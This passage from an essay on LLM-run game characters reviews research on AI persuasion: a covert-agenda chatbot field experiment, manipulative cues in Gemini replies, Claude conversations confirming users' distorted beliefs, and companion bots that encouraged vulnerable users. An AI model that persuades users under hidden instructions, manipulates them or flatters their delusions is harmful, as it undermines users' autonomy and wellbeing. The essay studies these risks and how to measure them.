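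This is one person's report, and the engineer had gone looking for an appealing character. It is still a useful counterexample to the idea that players are safe because they know what they are talking to, since the engineer had written the prompt and knew that Charlotte was a role.

### When role-play becomes belief

Some users start a conversation as play and end up believing what the chatbot tells them. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, a forum post for people in this situation, describes the usual signs. The chatbot chooses a name, often Nova, and writes about its gratitude or spiritual bliss at having a new identity. It may also help the user develop a supposed discovery about AI.

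One plausible explanation, which doesn't require the model to have a plan, is that it treats a user's request to reveal its true self as a request for fiction. It writes something mysterious, the user asks for more, and the model continues from a conversation that now includes the mysterious text. Sycophancy reinforces this by favouring whatever the user seems to enjoy. At some point the user stops treating the exchange as a story, but nothing marks the change, and the model may continue in the same style.

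The priest has a fixed creed and appears in an obvious game, so he has less room to drift. But if a player seriously asks him, "Is any of this true?", a model instructed to stay in character will probably say yes. That answer fits the character but is the wrong one to give a player who really wants to know, and the text alone may not show whether the question is part of the game.

Religious chatbots have no invented setting. *MessAIah*, an essay about a hypothetical AI church, describes some real precedents. By January 2026, users had held more than 13 million conversations with a "Jesus Christ" character on the companion service Character.AI. In 2024, an AI in the confessional of a chapel in Lucerne, Switzerland, held about 900 conversations in roughly two months, and two-thirds of the participants described the experience as spiritual.

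These figures show that people can find religious meaning in a conversation with something they know is a machine, but not that anyone changed their beliefs. People usually enter a confessional looking for something spiritual, and an unknown share of the 13 million conversations were probably jokes.

The most serious cases involve people who were already vulnerable. In 2024, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old American, died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He had become intensely attached to the character, even though it came from a famous work of fiction. His death led to a lawsuit.

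Companions have also endorsed violence. On Christmas Day 2021, a 19-year-old man entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. A London court later heard that he had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion on the app Replika. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. He was psychotic at the time. He had apparently formed his plan before he began using the app, so the chatbot seems to have encouraged an intention he already had.

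Nobody can work out a rate of harm from such cases. Millions of people use AI companions, and a few of them would have a crisis in any given year even if they didn't. The reports would look much the same whether companions occasionally caused serious harm or people in trouble tended to seek them out. The Gallup survey has the same problem on a larger scale. Young people who used AI as a companion reported more loneliness, but the survey could not show which came first.

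### Children and vulnerable players

The large persuasion experiments recruited adults, and Gallup's youngest respondents were 15, so there is little evidence about how much a persuasive character changes a child's beliefs. The effects may be larger in children, because people who knew less about the issue in the science-funding experiment changed their views more. A 12-year-old has had less time than an adult to form a view on whether effort is worthwhile, and has fewer successes and failures to test the priest's claims against.

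Researchers have built AI characters for children and for therapy, but Mian and colleagues found that neither kind had been stress-tested with hostile inputs. The main danger here, however, lies in sincere conversations, such as when a sad 14-year-old asks a priest character whether things will get better.

The creed's advice to "accept what you cannot change" may comfort an adult who worries too much, but to someone with depression, or a child who is being bullied, it could sound like a reason not to ask for help. A few players could take it that way, and the studio often can't tell from the text who they are. Some countries and states have begun to regulate companion apps partly for this reason.

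### Why the worry may be overblown

Players also manipulate the characters, which is the best evidence that they aren't helpless. In *Where Winds Meet*, one player told a guard called Zhao Dali that the player's character was pregnant with his child, demanded child support, and then said the baby had died. The guard responded as if all of it were true and called himself a failure, and his friendship score went up. Other players earned goodwill by promising a hungry family food that they never handed over.

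Players who treat a character as a toy are unlikely to adopt its beliefs. A guard who accepts an imaginary baby would probably also abandon his religion if a player pushed hard enough, just as the chatbot gave up its position in the debates on controversial topics. But All Things How relied largely on players' posts, and people are more likely to post about tormenting a guard than about a conversation that meant something to them. It also mentions players who enjoy encouraging the characters and talking through their worries.

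*The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction* (2026) suggests that live characters also demand more mental effort than scripted ones and that players trust them less, though they give players a greater sense of autonomy. Mian and colleagues list response times of 2.6 to 15 seconds for large models running online, and 40% of participants in the study with the 15-second delay complained about it. Most of these response times come from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, however, so a studio choosing a model today cannot count on long pauses to break players' immersion.

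A more general objection is that games have had scripted fanatics who try to persuade people for decades, and if they were dangerous, someone should have noticed by now. In *Skyrim* (2011), for example, a preacher called Heimskr stands in a town square and shouts about the god Talos. Millions of players have heard him, and he is better known for annoying them than for persuading them.

Scripted zealots such as Heimskr, the preacher in Skyrim, give every player the same speech, whereas a character run by a language model can hold a conversation. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues on British political issues, AI models were 41% or 52% more persuasive in conversation than through a written message, depending on the model. If the same advantage held in a game, a sermon that moved players by 2 points as a fixed speech would move them by about 3 as a conversation. Between 36% and 42% of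 the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained a month later.

That extra point is only an average, and it may not be the most important difference. A writer and probably an editor have read every line Heimskr can speak, and a player can hear them all and move on. The live priest never runs out of lines, and nobody at the studio reads them in advance. He can also respond to what a player types, which Heimskr cannot. For example, if a player says they lost their job that morning, the priest can explain why it was meant to happen.

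## How much persuasion happens in ordinary use

In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to discuss a particular issue, so everyone hears the arguments. A player can ignore a game's priest character, or visit him only for healing potions. The number of beliefs a game changes therefore depends on how many players meet persuasive content, how often and for how long. This exposure is low in general-purpose chatbots. When researchers gave a chatbot a hidden agenda for eight weeks, it shifted opinions about a tenth as much as one open argument did. A priest who preaches on every visit could expose players to persuasion far more often.

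### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

The best evidence on ordinary use comes from the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, which ran from June to October 2026. They emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota an invitation to use a chatbot with the usual features of ChatGPT or Claude, such as web search, voice and a phone app. People who already used another chatbot could import a summary of their preferences. For the first four weeks, participants did paid tasks such as planning a trip, and their average trust in the new chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

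The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks and paid them for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against their own view of universal basic income.
- For 1,106 people, it had no such instructions.
- Another 632 people also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

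The researchers gave the chatbot hidden instructions to add a sentence or two about basic income when the conversation turned to subjects like jobs, taxes or automation, and otherwise not to mention it. They chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits into talk about everyday money problems, both of which should make stealth persuasion easier.

| | Eight weeks of stealth | One overt conversation |
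|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval (SD) | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in the share on the chatbot's side of a $1,500 monthly payment (pp) | 1 | 21 |

The stealth effect is less than one point on a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, and is barely distinguishable from zero. It passed the researchers' preregistered one-sided test, which looks only for a shift in the intended direction, but its confidence interval starts at zero. The interval for the 1 percentage point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no sign of the effect growing.

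### Low exposure explains only part of it

Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to hear about basic income at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, the researchers then added an economic story to the chatbot's daily news digest and suggested conversations about money on its home page. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had encountered basic income, which came up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations. A more divisive issue would have given the chatbot even fewer opportunities to raise it, since immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations on the platform and abortion in 0.04%.

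The 0.034 SD is an average over the whole stealth group, including people who never heard an argument. To estimate the effect on those who did, the researchers divided this average by the increase in exposure that the hidden instructions caused. They counted people as exposed if they had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side, and the exposed share was 51 percentage points higher in the stealth group than in the other groups.

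0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

In the stealth group, 51 of every 100 people heard an argument because of the instructions. If the other 49 were unaffected, those 51 must have shifted about twice as far as the group average. The researchers estimate their shift at 0.068, using unrounded figures. This assumes that the instructions influenced people only through the conversations the researchers counted. If vaguer mentions of basic income also changed some minds, the true effect of hearing an argument is smaller.

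One openly persuasive conversation changed people's views about ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden persuasion. Low exposure to the hidden arguments accounts for a factor of about two, which leaves a roughly fivefold difference. Even people who received the hidden arguments hardly changed their views.

The two models that ran the chatbot were able to argue for basic income. In a separate experiment, a single overt conversation shifted views on the policy by 0.56 SD with one model and 0.82 SD with the other. But the models had little opportunity to argue for it in the field experiment. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one, and the user was usually busy with something else.

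Fading over time probably also reduces the measured effect. Among people who had an opening for a conversation about basic income within 24 hours of the final survey, the same division gives an effect of 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the overt effect. With a seven-day window, it gives 0.087 SD. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers did the analysis after seeing their results and people with recent openings may differ from the rest.

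In the stealth group, participants' views shifted by about the same amount whether the chatbot was predicted to have many or few chances to raise the topic. The researchers made these predictions by replaying each participant's earlier conversations. The third of the group with the most predicted chances had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, and the third with the fewest had 0.78.

This is weaker evidence against an effect of repetition than it seems. Participants in the stealth group had about 1.2 persuasive conversations each, so if all conversations had equal effects, each would add roughly 0.03 SD. The top third would then have moved about 0.03 SD further than the bottom third, and the experiment was too small to detect that reliably. It also compared people who heard one argument with people who heard two, whereas a game might deliver dozens.

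### What users noticed

People in the stealth group rated the chatbot slightly higher for trying to persuade them (by 0.13 of a point on a five-point scale) and for feeling biased (by 0.12). They were less willing to recommend it (by 0.13) or to keep using it (by 0.14). Their dislike was mild, since their trust in it did not fall and they sent about as many messages as everyone else.

Velez and colleagues argue that this limits what a company can do in secret, because if its chatbot argues more forcefully, more users will notice and some will leave. People's sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them rose by 1.55 SD in the overt conversation, compared with 0.13 SD with the stealth chatbot.

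Games offer much less of this protection. Players expect a preacher character to preach, so a player who notices the persuasion has no reason to complain to the studio or uninstall the game.

### When the product brings up the topic

Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a pilot that is closer to a game. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot and randomly assigned 4,423 users to a version with hidden instructions either to argue that social media benefits mental health or to give a balanced account. The product's setup therefore determined the topic, and the first version of the chatbot took a side without disclosing it.

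The one-sided chatbot moved opinions 0.17 SD further towards its position than the balanced one did. The difference fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and to 0.03 SD, indistinguishable from zero, after about nine. On a scale with an SD of 25, the initial effect is about 4 points. By comparison, the effect was just under 1 point for eight weeks of stealth persuasion and 9 points for the overt conversation.

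The pilot was less rigorous than the main experiment because the researchers had not registered it in advance. A model could also cite plenty of published research on the pilot's topic, but not on a made-up creed. Still, 4 points is a better starting guess for the priest than either of the other two figures, because a player who enters the temple has come to a place where the creed is the topic.

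### What people ask chatbots about

The field experiment paid people to use a chatbot often, but records of unpaid use also suggest that chatbots have few opportunities to persuade people about politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week in September. About 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Only 0.51% were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for.

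*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, a post from the research newsletter Free Systems, uses Anthropic's data from April and May to estimate that about half a percent of conversations were about politics, about the same share as home furnishing. This is far below 5.75% because the category is narrower. Only 3% of these political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, while almost half ended in an explanation. However, the way a model frames an explanation can also shift opinions slightly, even when the explanation is correct.

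The rates rise when people have a decision to make. In states with a primary election in May, the share of political conversations rose by about 20%. On Election Day in November, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of American conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, ten times the September figure. People were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide in low-profile contests, such as races for judge. Most voters know least about these contests, and several experiments have found that people who know little about an issue are easier to persuade. The yearly average can therefore be low even if, on a few days, many people want guidance on something they have no opinion about.

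All these figures describe one company's users. In surveys by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos in spring 2026, about 4% of American adults said they had used Claude in the past week. Much of Claude's use is for programming, so users of other chatbots may talk about politics more.

### How often conversations go wrong

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment, which covers false beliefs about reality, value judgements that are not really the user's own, and actions that don't fit the user's values. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations and another graded the rest from "none" to "severe", so that no person had to read them.

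| What the graders looked for | Share of conversations | Per 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that the user had taken on a distorted view | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |
| User in a severely vulnerable state | about 0.3% | about 300,000 |

The last column matters because a large chatbot could plausibly have 100 million conversations in a day. Sharma and colleagues consider the second and third rows lower limits, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice often don't return to say so. The grading was approximate. More than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale the model could still confuse "moderate" with "severe".

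In the most common pattern among these cases, the user already suspected something, such as that colleagues were spying on them, and the model kept confirming it. Users typically looked for this confirmation and built on it. Most cases did not involve a model talking someone into a new belief. The study therefore mainly measures how often sycophancy strengthens a belief, and provides less evidence about how often a model with its own message persuades someone.

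The rates also depend heavily on the subject. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software. A player who asks the priest about a breakup is having a conversation about relationships, even if the game is classified as entertainment.

The researchers found no clear case in which a user had adopted value judgements that were not their own. But transcripts rarely show what someone's values were before the conversation, and a player who has become more fatalistic will not necessarily say so. The finding therefore offers little reassurance to a studio whose game includes a priest character, because the game's chat logs could also show no sign of persuasion that had occurred.

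### Campaign texts in the 2026 midterms

In the American midterm elections, campaigns tried AI persuasion outside experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how a growing number of them used language models to text voters. The campaign gives the model approved material and instructions on how to engage people, and the model can hold thousands of conversations a day. Usually a person writes the first message, and the model takes over if the voter replies.

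Before a 2026 court election in Wisconsin, an AI assistant texted more than 1.1 million voters in support of one candidate, and just over 10,000 (about 0.9%) responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7% responded, and 10 to 20% of those who did stayed engaged for an hour or more.

A partner at one texting firm gave higher figures in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, saying that 5 to 10% of people respond and that 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. The firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. Both claims can be true if the firm texts each person several times, or if many responses are too short to count as conversations. The firm sells the service, so it has a reason to choose the more flattering number.

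If a campaign texted 100,000 people and got the 1.7% response rate, 1,700 would reply and 170 to 340 would stay for a long conversation. If 21 in 100 of those changed sides, as in the overt conversation about basic income, the campaign would gain 36 to 71 supporters. Even a very persuasive model might have almost no effect on the result, because so few people would talk to it for long.

### The attention argument

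Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, concludes from facts like these that being persuasive is easy compared with getting someone's attention. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, once the cost of reaching people is included, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with about $100 with traditional campaigning. Generating the model's text costs almost nothing, so the saving would be much larger than a quarter to a half if getting people's attention were also free.

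Tadepalli adds that people who volunteer for an experiment have already agreed to read long, dense messages from a source they have no reason to distrust, whereas canvassers first have to get voters to listen.

Tadepalli also looks for large effects in the midterms and finds none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of it. If the advertisements had worked well, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because advertisements don't hold conversations, polls miss for many reasons, and Republicans might have done worse without the spending. The failure of foreign influence operations is stronger evidence, because some of them had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts after nobody else replied.

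The simplest good reply to the attention argument is that small average effects add up across many people. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that even their stealth effect could matter in a close election. How close the election would have to be depends on how many people use the chatbot. If a chatbot used by 4% of adults changed the votes of one in a hundred of its users, it would change 0.04% of votes, which would decide very few elections. A chatbot used by half of all adults would change 0.5%, which would decide some. Free Systems makes a similar point about Facebook, whose executives used to say that only about 6% of what users saw was political. Many people still thought that share could affect elections because the platform was so large.

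An average can also hide large effects on a few people. The stealth effect could come entirely from one person in forty moving two points on the five-point scale, for example from opposing the policy to supporting it. One weak sign of such uneven effects is that people who trusted the chatbot beforehand moved more than those who did not (0.060 SD compared with 0.021), but chance could explain the gap. In the Claude conversations, signs of a distorted view or a regretted action were more common when the user was vulnerable, attached to the model or inclined to treat it as an authority. People in those groups are a small share of users, and an experiment on 3,000 volunteers includes few of them.

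People are using chatbots more, and for more personal things. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They don't know why. Different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have come to trust the model more. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trains on ratings could reinforce the pattern.

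The main weakness of the attention argument when applied to games is that the studio already has the player's attention. The player has bought the game, set aside an evening for it and walked into the temple. Attention to the creed is still scarce, because many players skip dialogue to get back to the fighting. A studio removes that obstacle too if it rewards players for talking to the priest, for example with a better sword.

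### An estimate for a game with a million players

No one has measured how many players a character like the priest would persuade, but a rough calculation shows which unknowns matter most. Every input below is an assumption.

| Input | Assumed value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 1,000,000 | Invented |
| Players who have one long argument with the priest | 5% | A guess |
| Players who switch to the priest's side because of it | 21 in 100 | The overt conversation about basic income |
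| Share of the effect that lasts | 14% | The contest with expert persuaders, after ten months |

The number of players who switch immediately is 1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.21 = 10,500. About ten months later, the number still persuaded is 10,500 × 0.14 = 1,470, or roughly 1,500. These are net figures, so if some players react against the sermon and become less fatalistic, more than 10,500 must have become more fatalistic.

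The next table shows what happens when one input changes at a time, and then when all three change together. The range for how much of the effect lasts, 3% to 26%, reflects the uncertainty in the ten-month result. The upper value for switching, 25 in 100, is the top of the confidence interval for the overt conversation. The other values are guesses.

| Assumption changed | Players at once | Ten months later |
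|---|---|---|
| None | 10,500 | 1,470 |
| 1% argue with the priest | 2,100 | 294 |
| 50% argue with the priest | 105,000 | 14,700 |
| 5 in 100 switch | 2,500 | 350 |
| 25 in 100 switch | 12,500 | 1,750 |
| 3% of the effect lasts | 10,500 | 315 |
| 26% of the effect lasts | 10,500 | 2,730 |
| All three low | 500 | 15 |
| All three high | 125,000 | 32,500 |

The long-run figure could be anywhere from 15 to 32,500, so the estimate of 1,500 is too uncertain to use as a forecast. Most of that range comes from exposure, which varies by a factor of 50 in the table, compared with 5 for switching and about 9 for durability. Exposure is also the only input the studio can read directly from its logs, so the studio can narrow the range once people are playing.

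The calculation leaves out the other 950,000 players, who may hear the priest only in passing. If passing remarks worked as well as eight weeks of stealth persuasion did, about 1 in 100 of these players would switch. That is 9,500 people, almost as many as the long arguments produce, so a studio that looks only at long conversations could miss almost half of the effect. The true number could also be zero, because the confidence interval for the 1 in 100 estimate includes zero.

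### Why a creed may behave differently

The least reliable step in the estimate is using a policy question to stand in for a creed. For the figure of 21 in 100, Velez and colleagues counted neutral answers as opposition to the $1,500 payment, so someone who moved from "neither" to "somewhat support" counted as a switch. Fatalism has no such dividing line, so a player can become a little more convinced that effort is pointless without switching sides.

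Few people have firm views on basic income, but most adults have some experience of what happens when they try hard or give up, and many follow a religion that teaches something about it. This suggests that fewer than 21 in 100 would switch.

How long the effect lasts is even harder to guess. Few people think about basic income again after a survey, so the argument fades from memory. A player who half believes in accepting their lot will meet situations where the idea applies, such as a rejected job application. Each one could remind them of the creed and strengthen their belief in it, or show them that it is bad advice.

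The harm per person differs as well. One more supporter of basic income has little effect on anyone, including that supporter. If one of the 1,500 players stops looking for work or puts off seeing a doctor, the harm to that player could be serious. Converting people to a creed could therefore matter more than converting a larger number to a policy.

### A character can raise its creed in every session

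The hidden chatbot had about one persuasive conversation per person in eight weeks. A player who visits the temple twice a week would hear 16 sermons in that time. The estimate above counts only one long argument per player, so it leaves out this repetition.

Repetition adds more when more of each sermon's effect remains at the start of the next. Suppose each sermon raises a player's agreement with fatalism by 1 point on a 0 to 100 scale, and 70% of the accumulated effect remains at the next visit. After two sermons the player is 1 + 0.7 = 1.7 points above where they started, and after three, 2.2 points. The total levels off at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 3.3 points, and the 16 sermons are enough to reach it. If the player visits only once a month and 40% remains between visits, the total levels off at 1.7 points.

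In this model, the effect starts to fade once a player stops visiting the priest, and frequent visits matter mainly because they renew it. A game that people finish in two weeks would have little lasting effect. An online game that they play for years would keep the effect near its upper level for as long as they kept visiting, so a survey of former players would underestimate the effect on current players.

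Both inputs are invented. The assumption that every sermon adds the same amount is also probably too pessimistic, because a player who has heard the story about the saint and the river will skip it next time. But a live model can produce a new story on each visit, so players may take longer to tire of it.

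## How to test a product for persuasion nobody planned

A studio can replace most of the guesses in that estimate with measurements from its own game. The main test is a randomized trial in which some players meet the priest as designed and others meet a version of him without the creed. If the studio asks players about their beliefs beforehand, a few hundred people per group are enough to detect a shift of 4 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Cheaper tests that use models in place of players can help the studio decide what to look for, but so far they predict changes in belief poorly.

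### List the beliefs first

Before looking at any data, the studio should write down which real-world beliefs the game could change. For the priest, the obvious one is that most people do better to accept their lot than to fight it. Related beliefs may change too, such as beliefs about whether hard work pays off or whether it is worth complaining about an unfair boss.

The studio should then pick one belief as the main outcome and stick to it. If it tests ten unrelated beliefs at the usual 5% level, it has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one false alarm even when the game changes none of them. Testing each belief at the 0.5% level lowers that chance to about 5%, but raises the number of players needed by about 70%.

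It helps to publish the analysis plan before collecting outcome data, so that readers know to allow for any departures from it. Velez and colleagues did this and later reported six departures. In one case, they ran a required check eleven hours after the final survey opened, when they had already seen preliminary results.

Players should not be able to guess which question matters. Velez and colleagues put their weekly question about basic income among questions on other policies. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing, while the model sometimes had a hidden aim. They measured beliefs with a 0 to 100 slider because a scale with only a few steps can miss small shifts. They also asked how confident people were. A studio needs a confidence question to notice players who already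 agreed with the priest and became surer.

Google DeepMind's method also measures actions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro argued with participants about public policy, investments or food supplements. Participants could then, for example, sign a petition or give up part of their bonus for a donation, an investment or a trial of a supplement. The charities, funds and supplements did not exist, which kept the risk low while the choices still felt real. To test whether a creed of acceptance influences players, the studio could offer them a hard puzzle with a small prize after the session and record how long they keep trying.

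Akbulut and colleagues also found that results from one country may not hold in another. Outcomes in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A studio that sells its game worldwide should therefore run the trial in more than one market.

### Read what the characters say

Reading transcripts takes little work and can reveal beliefs that nobody thought to list. The studio can also reuse opening messages from earlier conversations instead of waiting for new ones. Velez and colleagues did this before their experiment, feeding real opening messages to the chatbot under draft instructions. With the first draft, the chatbot raised basic income in 8 of 40 conversations when it supported the policy but in only 2 of 40 when it opposed it, so they rewrote the prompt.

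A studio can replay playtest messages in the same way and count how often the priest applies his creed to the player's own life. It should also test the herbalist and the library, because an audit found persuasive techniques in nearly all the ordinary AI answers it examined. The studio should repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model.

With thousands of replies, a second model has to label most of them. Akbulut and colleagues used one to detect eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt and false urgency, after checking its labels against people's. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when they instructed it to use such cues, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive. The second condition is closer to the priest, who has a goal but no orders to manipulate. Conversations with simulated users produced higher rates than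 conversations with real users, which is a good reason to test with messages from real players.

A high count of manipulative replies doesn't necessarily mean a large effect on beliefs. One version of Gemini gave more than three times as many manipulative replies as the other, but often changed no more minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in beliefs, while maligning other groups was correlated with more. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a studio could remove every appeal to guilt and leave the priest just as persuasive. Removing them is still worthwhile, because players deserve not to be manipulated even when the manipulation doesn't work.

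### Build three versions of the temple

The trial needs to compare the priest as designed with at least one other version of him. Two comparisons are useful, and each tests something different.

| Compared with the live priest who preaches | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| A live priest without a creed | The effect of the creed |
| A scripted priest with the same creed | What live conversation adds to a fixed sermon |

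If the studio can run only one comparison, it should compare the live priest with a priest who has no creed. A scripted sermon may itself persuade people, so the live priest could look harmless next to it. Akbulut and colleagues compared Gemini with cards that gave one-sided arguments, and in the health studies the cards worked unusually well. People who talked to the version of Gemini given only a hidden goal were less likely to strengthen their belief than people who read the cards, but this doesn't show that Gemini had no effect.

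The versions should otherwise be identical. Velez and colleagues gave both groups the same system prompt, apart from the paragraph about basic income. A priest without a creed should have other things to talk about, be as friendly as the priest with one, and give the same rewards. Otherwise players may leave him sooner, and the trial would partly measure the effect of time spent in the temple.

Software should randomly assign each player to a version and keep them in it throughout. To make the groups more alike, Velez and colleagues first sorted people into blocks of 20 with similar opinions, habits and trust in the chatbot, then randomized within each block.

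The analysis should include every player the software assigned to a group, even those who never enter the temple, because players who choose to stay for a sermon probably already liked the creed more. The studio should also check who drops out. If preaching drives away the players who dislike it, those who remain will look more persuaded than they are. In the basic income experiment, about 81% of each group answered the final survey, so dropout was unlikely to distort the result.

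The studio must also decide whether to send players to the priest or let them play freely. Paying people to talk to him for 15 minutes measures the effect of the conversation itself and requires fewer players. Free play measures the effect across everyone who plays the game, including those who ignore him. It makes sense to start with the paid conversations and move to free play if they show an effect. But a single conversation can't rule out an effect that builds up over months, so a game designed for daily visits needs the longer free-play trial even if the short conversations show no effect.

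### Work out how many players to recruit

The usual standard is a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. The number of players needed in each group is then:

n = 15.7 × (SD ÷ effect)²

The 15.7 comes from two requirements. To be significant, the measured difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors larger than this threshold, or 2.80 in total. With n players in each group, the standard error is SD × √(2/n). Setting the effect equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives a multiplier of 2 × 2.80² = 15.7.

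The last column of the table shows what happens if the studio also asks players about the belief before they play and adjusts for their answers.

| Effect to detect | Players per group | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD (one open argument about basic income) | 120 | 44 |
| 0.16 SD (4 points if the SD is 25) | 610 | 220 |
| 0.08 SD (2 points if the SD is 25) | 2,450 | 880 |
| 0.034 SD (eight weeks of stealth persuasion) | 13,600 | 4,900 |

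Halving the average effect quadruples the number of players a trial needs. If a sermon moves its listeners by 4 points but half the players skip the temple, the average shift is 2 points, and the trial needs 2,450 players per group instead of the 610 it would need if everyone heard the sermon.

The last column assumes that answers before and after correlate at 0.8, as in the example with 400 players. Adjusting for the earlier answers then shrinks the standard error to 0.6 times its unadjusted size, so the trial needs 0.6² = 36% of the players. Asking several times beforehand helps more. Velez and colleagues used six earlier measurements of each person's views on basic income, among other things. Their standard error of 0.018 SD was roughly half of what an unadjusted comparison would have given, so they needed about a quarter as many people. The same reduction would lower the 13,600 in the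 table to about 3,400.

Researchers can easily count this saving twice. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, the SD of the change in each person's rating was about 22 points. In a similar trial, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), it was 22.6 in one group and 25.0 in the other. With an SD of 22, detecting a 2-point shift takes 15.7 × (22 ÷ 2)² ≈ 1,900 players per group. Because 22 is the SD of the changes, this calculation already subtracts each player's earlier answer. Adjusting statistically for that answer takes fewer players than subtracting it, because adjustment allows for extreme first answers drifting back towards the middle. If the two ratings are equally spread and correlate at 0.6, adjustment lowers the 1,900 to about 1,500. Multiplying 1,900 by 0.36 would count the saving twice and leave the trial far too small.

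Finally, the studio should decide in advance how large a shift it would accept, because "no significant difference" can just mean that the trial was small. If the studio designs the trial to detect a 2-point shift and measures a difference of zero, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.4 to 1.4 points, which rules out a 2-point shift but not a 1-point one.

### Ask again weeks later

To see whether the effect lasts, the studio should plan a second survey from the start and send it to every group. Velez and colleagues had planned one for four weeks after their eight-week experiment, but cancelled it because the first effect was so small. This saved money, but they couldn't tell whether the small effect lasted.

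The later survey needs more players, because the effect has usually faded and some people don't reply. In the social media pilot, about 60% of the effect remained after three weeks. Detecting an effect 60% as large takes 1 ÷ 0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as many players, so the number needed rises from 220 per group to about 610. The pilot also lost about one in seven respondents between the two surveys, so the studio would have to recruit about 710 per group. If the studio is worried about lasting change, it should plan the whole trial around that number.

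### Look for the few who move a lot

In the advice experiment, the median change in belief was close to zero, but the standard deviation was 22 points, so some people's beliefs must have changed a lot.

The studio has to compare the share of players with large shifts in the group that heard the creed with the share in the control group, because ratings also vary at random. If changes in the control group follow a bell curve centered on zero with an SD of 22, about 18% of those players will rise by 20 points or more without hearing the creed. Detecting an increase from 18% to 20% would take about 6,000 players per group, more than most studios can recruit. Averaging several questions about the same belief reduces the random variation in each player's rating, so the studio can detect real shifts with fewer players.

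Separating players by their starting beliefs also helps. Akbulut and colleagues separately report belief "flips" among people who began by disagreeing and "strengthening" among those who began neutral or in agreement. For the priest, strengthening may be more worrying, since a player who already suspects that effort is pointless has less reason to argue back.

The studio should then interview the players in both groups whose answers changed the most. It may learn that a player misread the slider, or is still thinking about something the priest said about their divorce.

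No trial can safely recruit the people at greatest risk, such as teenagers with depression, to see whether a sermon makes them worse. The studio has to rely instead on specialists who play vulnerable users, and on careful monitoring after release.

### Cheaper substitutes and how they fail

*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* is a talk by Gausen (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The talk, given at an event of the research organisation FAR.AI, lists five ways to measure AI influence. From least to most demanding, they are tests of what a model refuses to do, automated conversations with simulated users, attacks by experts, monitoring of real chat logs and randomized trials with people. Automated tests are the most common. Gausen's team considers randomized trials the best method because influence depends on who the user is, how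 long the contact lasts and where it takes place, none of which can be seen in a model's replies.

The institute's trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, by Kirk and colleagues, also shows why the studio can't use players' enjoyment as a warning sign. Over a month, the 3,500 participants came to want the chatbots' company more while liking it less. They became most attached to the moderately relationship-seeking version, which the studio could miss if it tested only the coldest and warmest priests.

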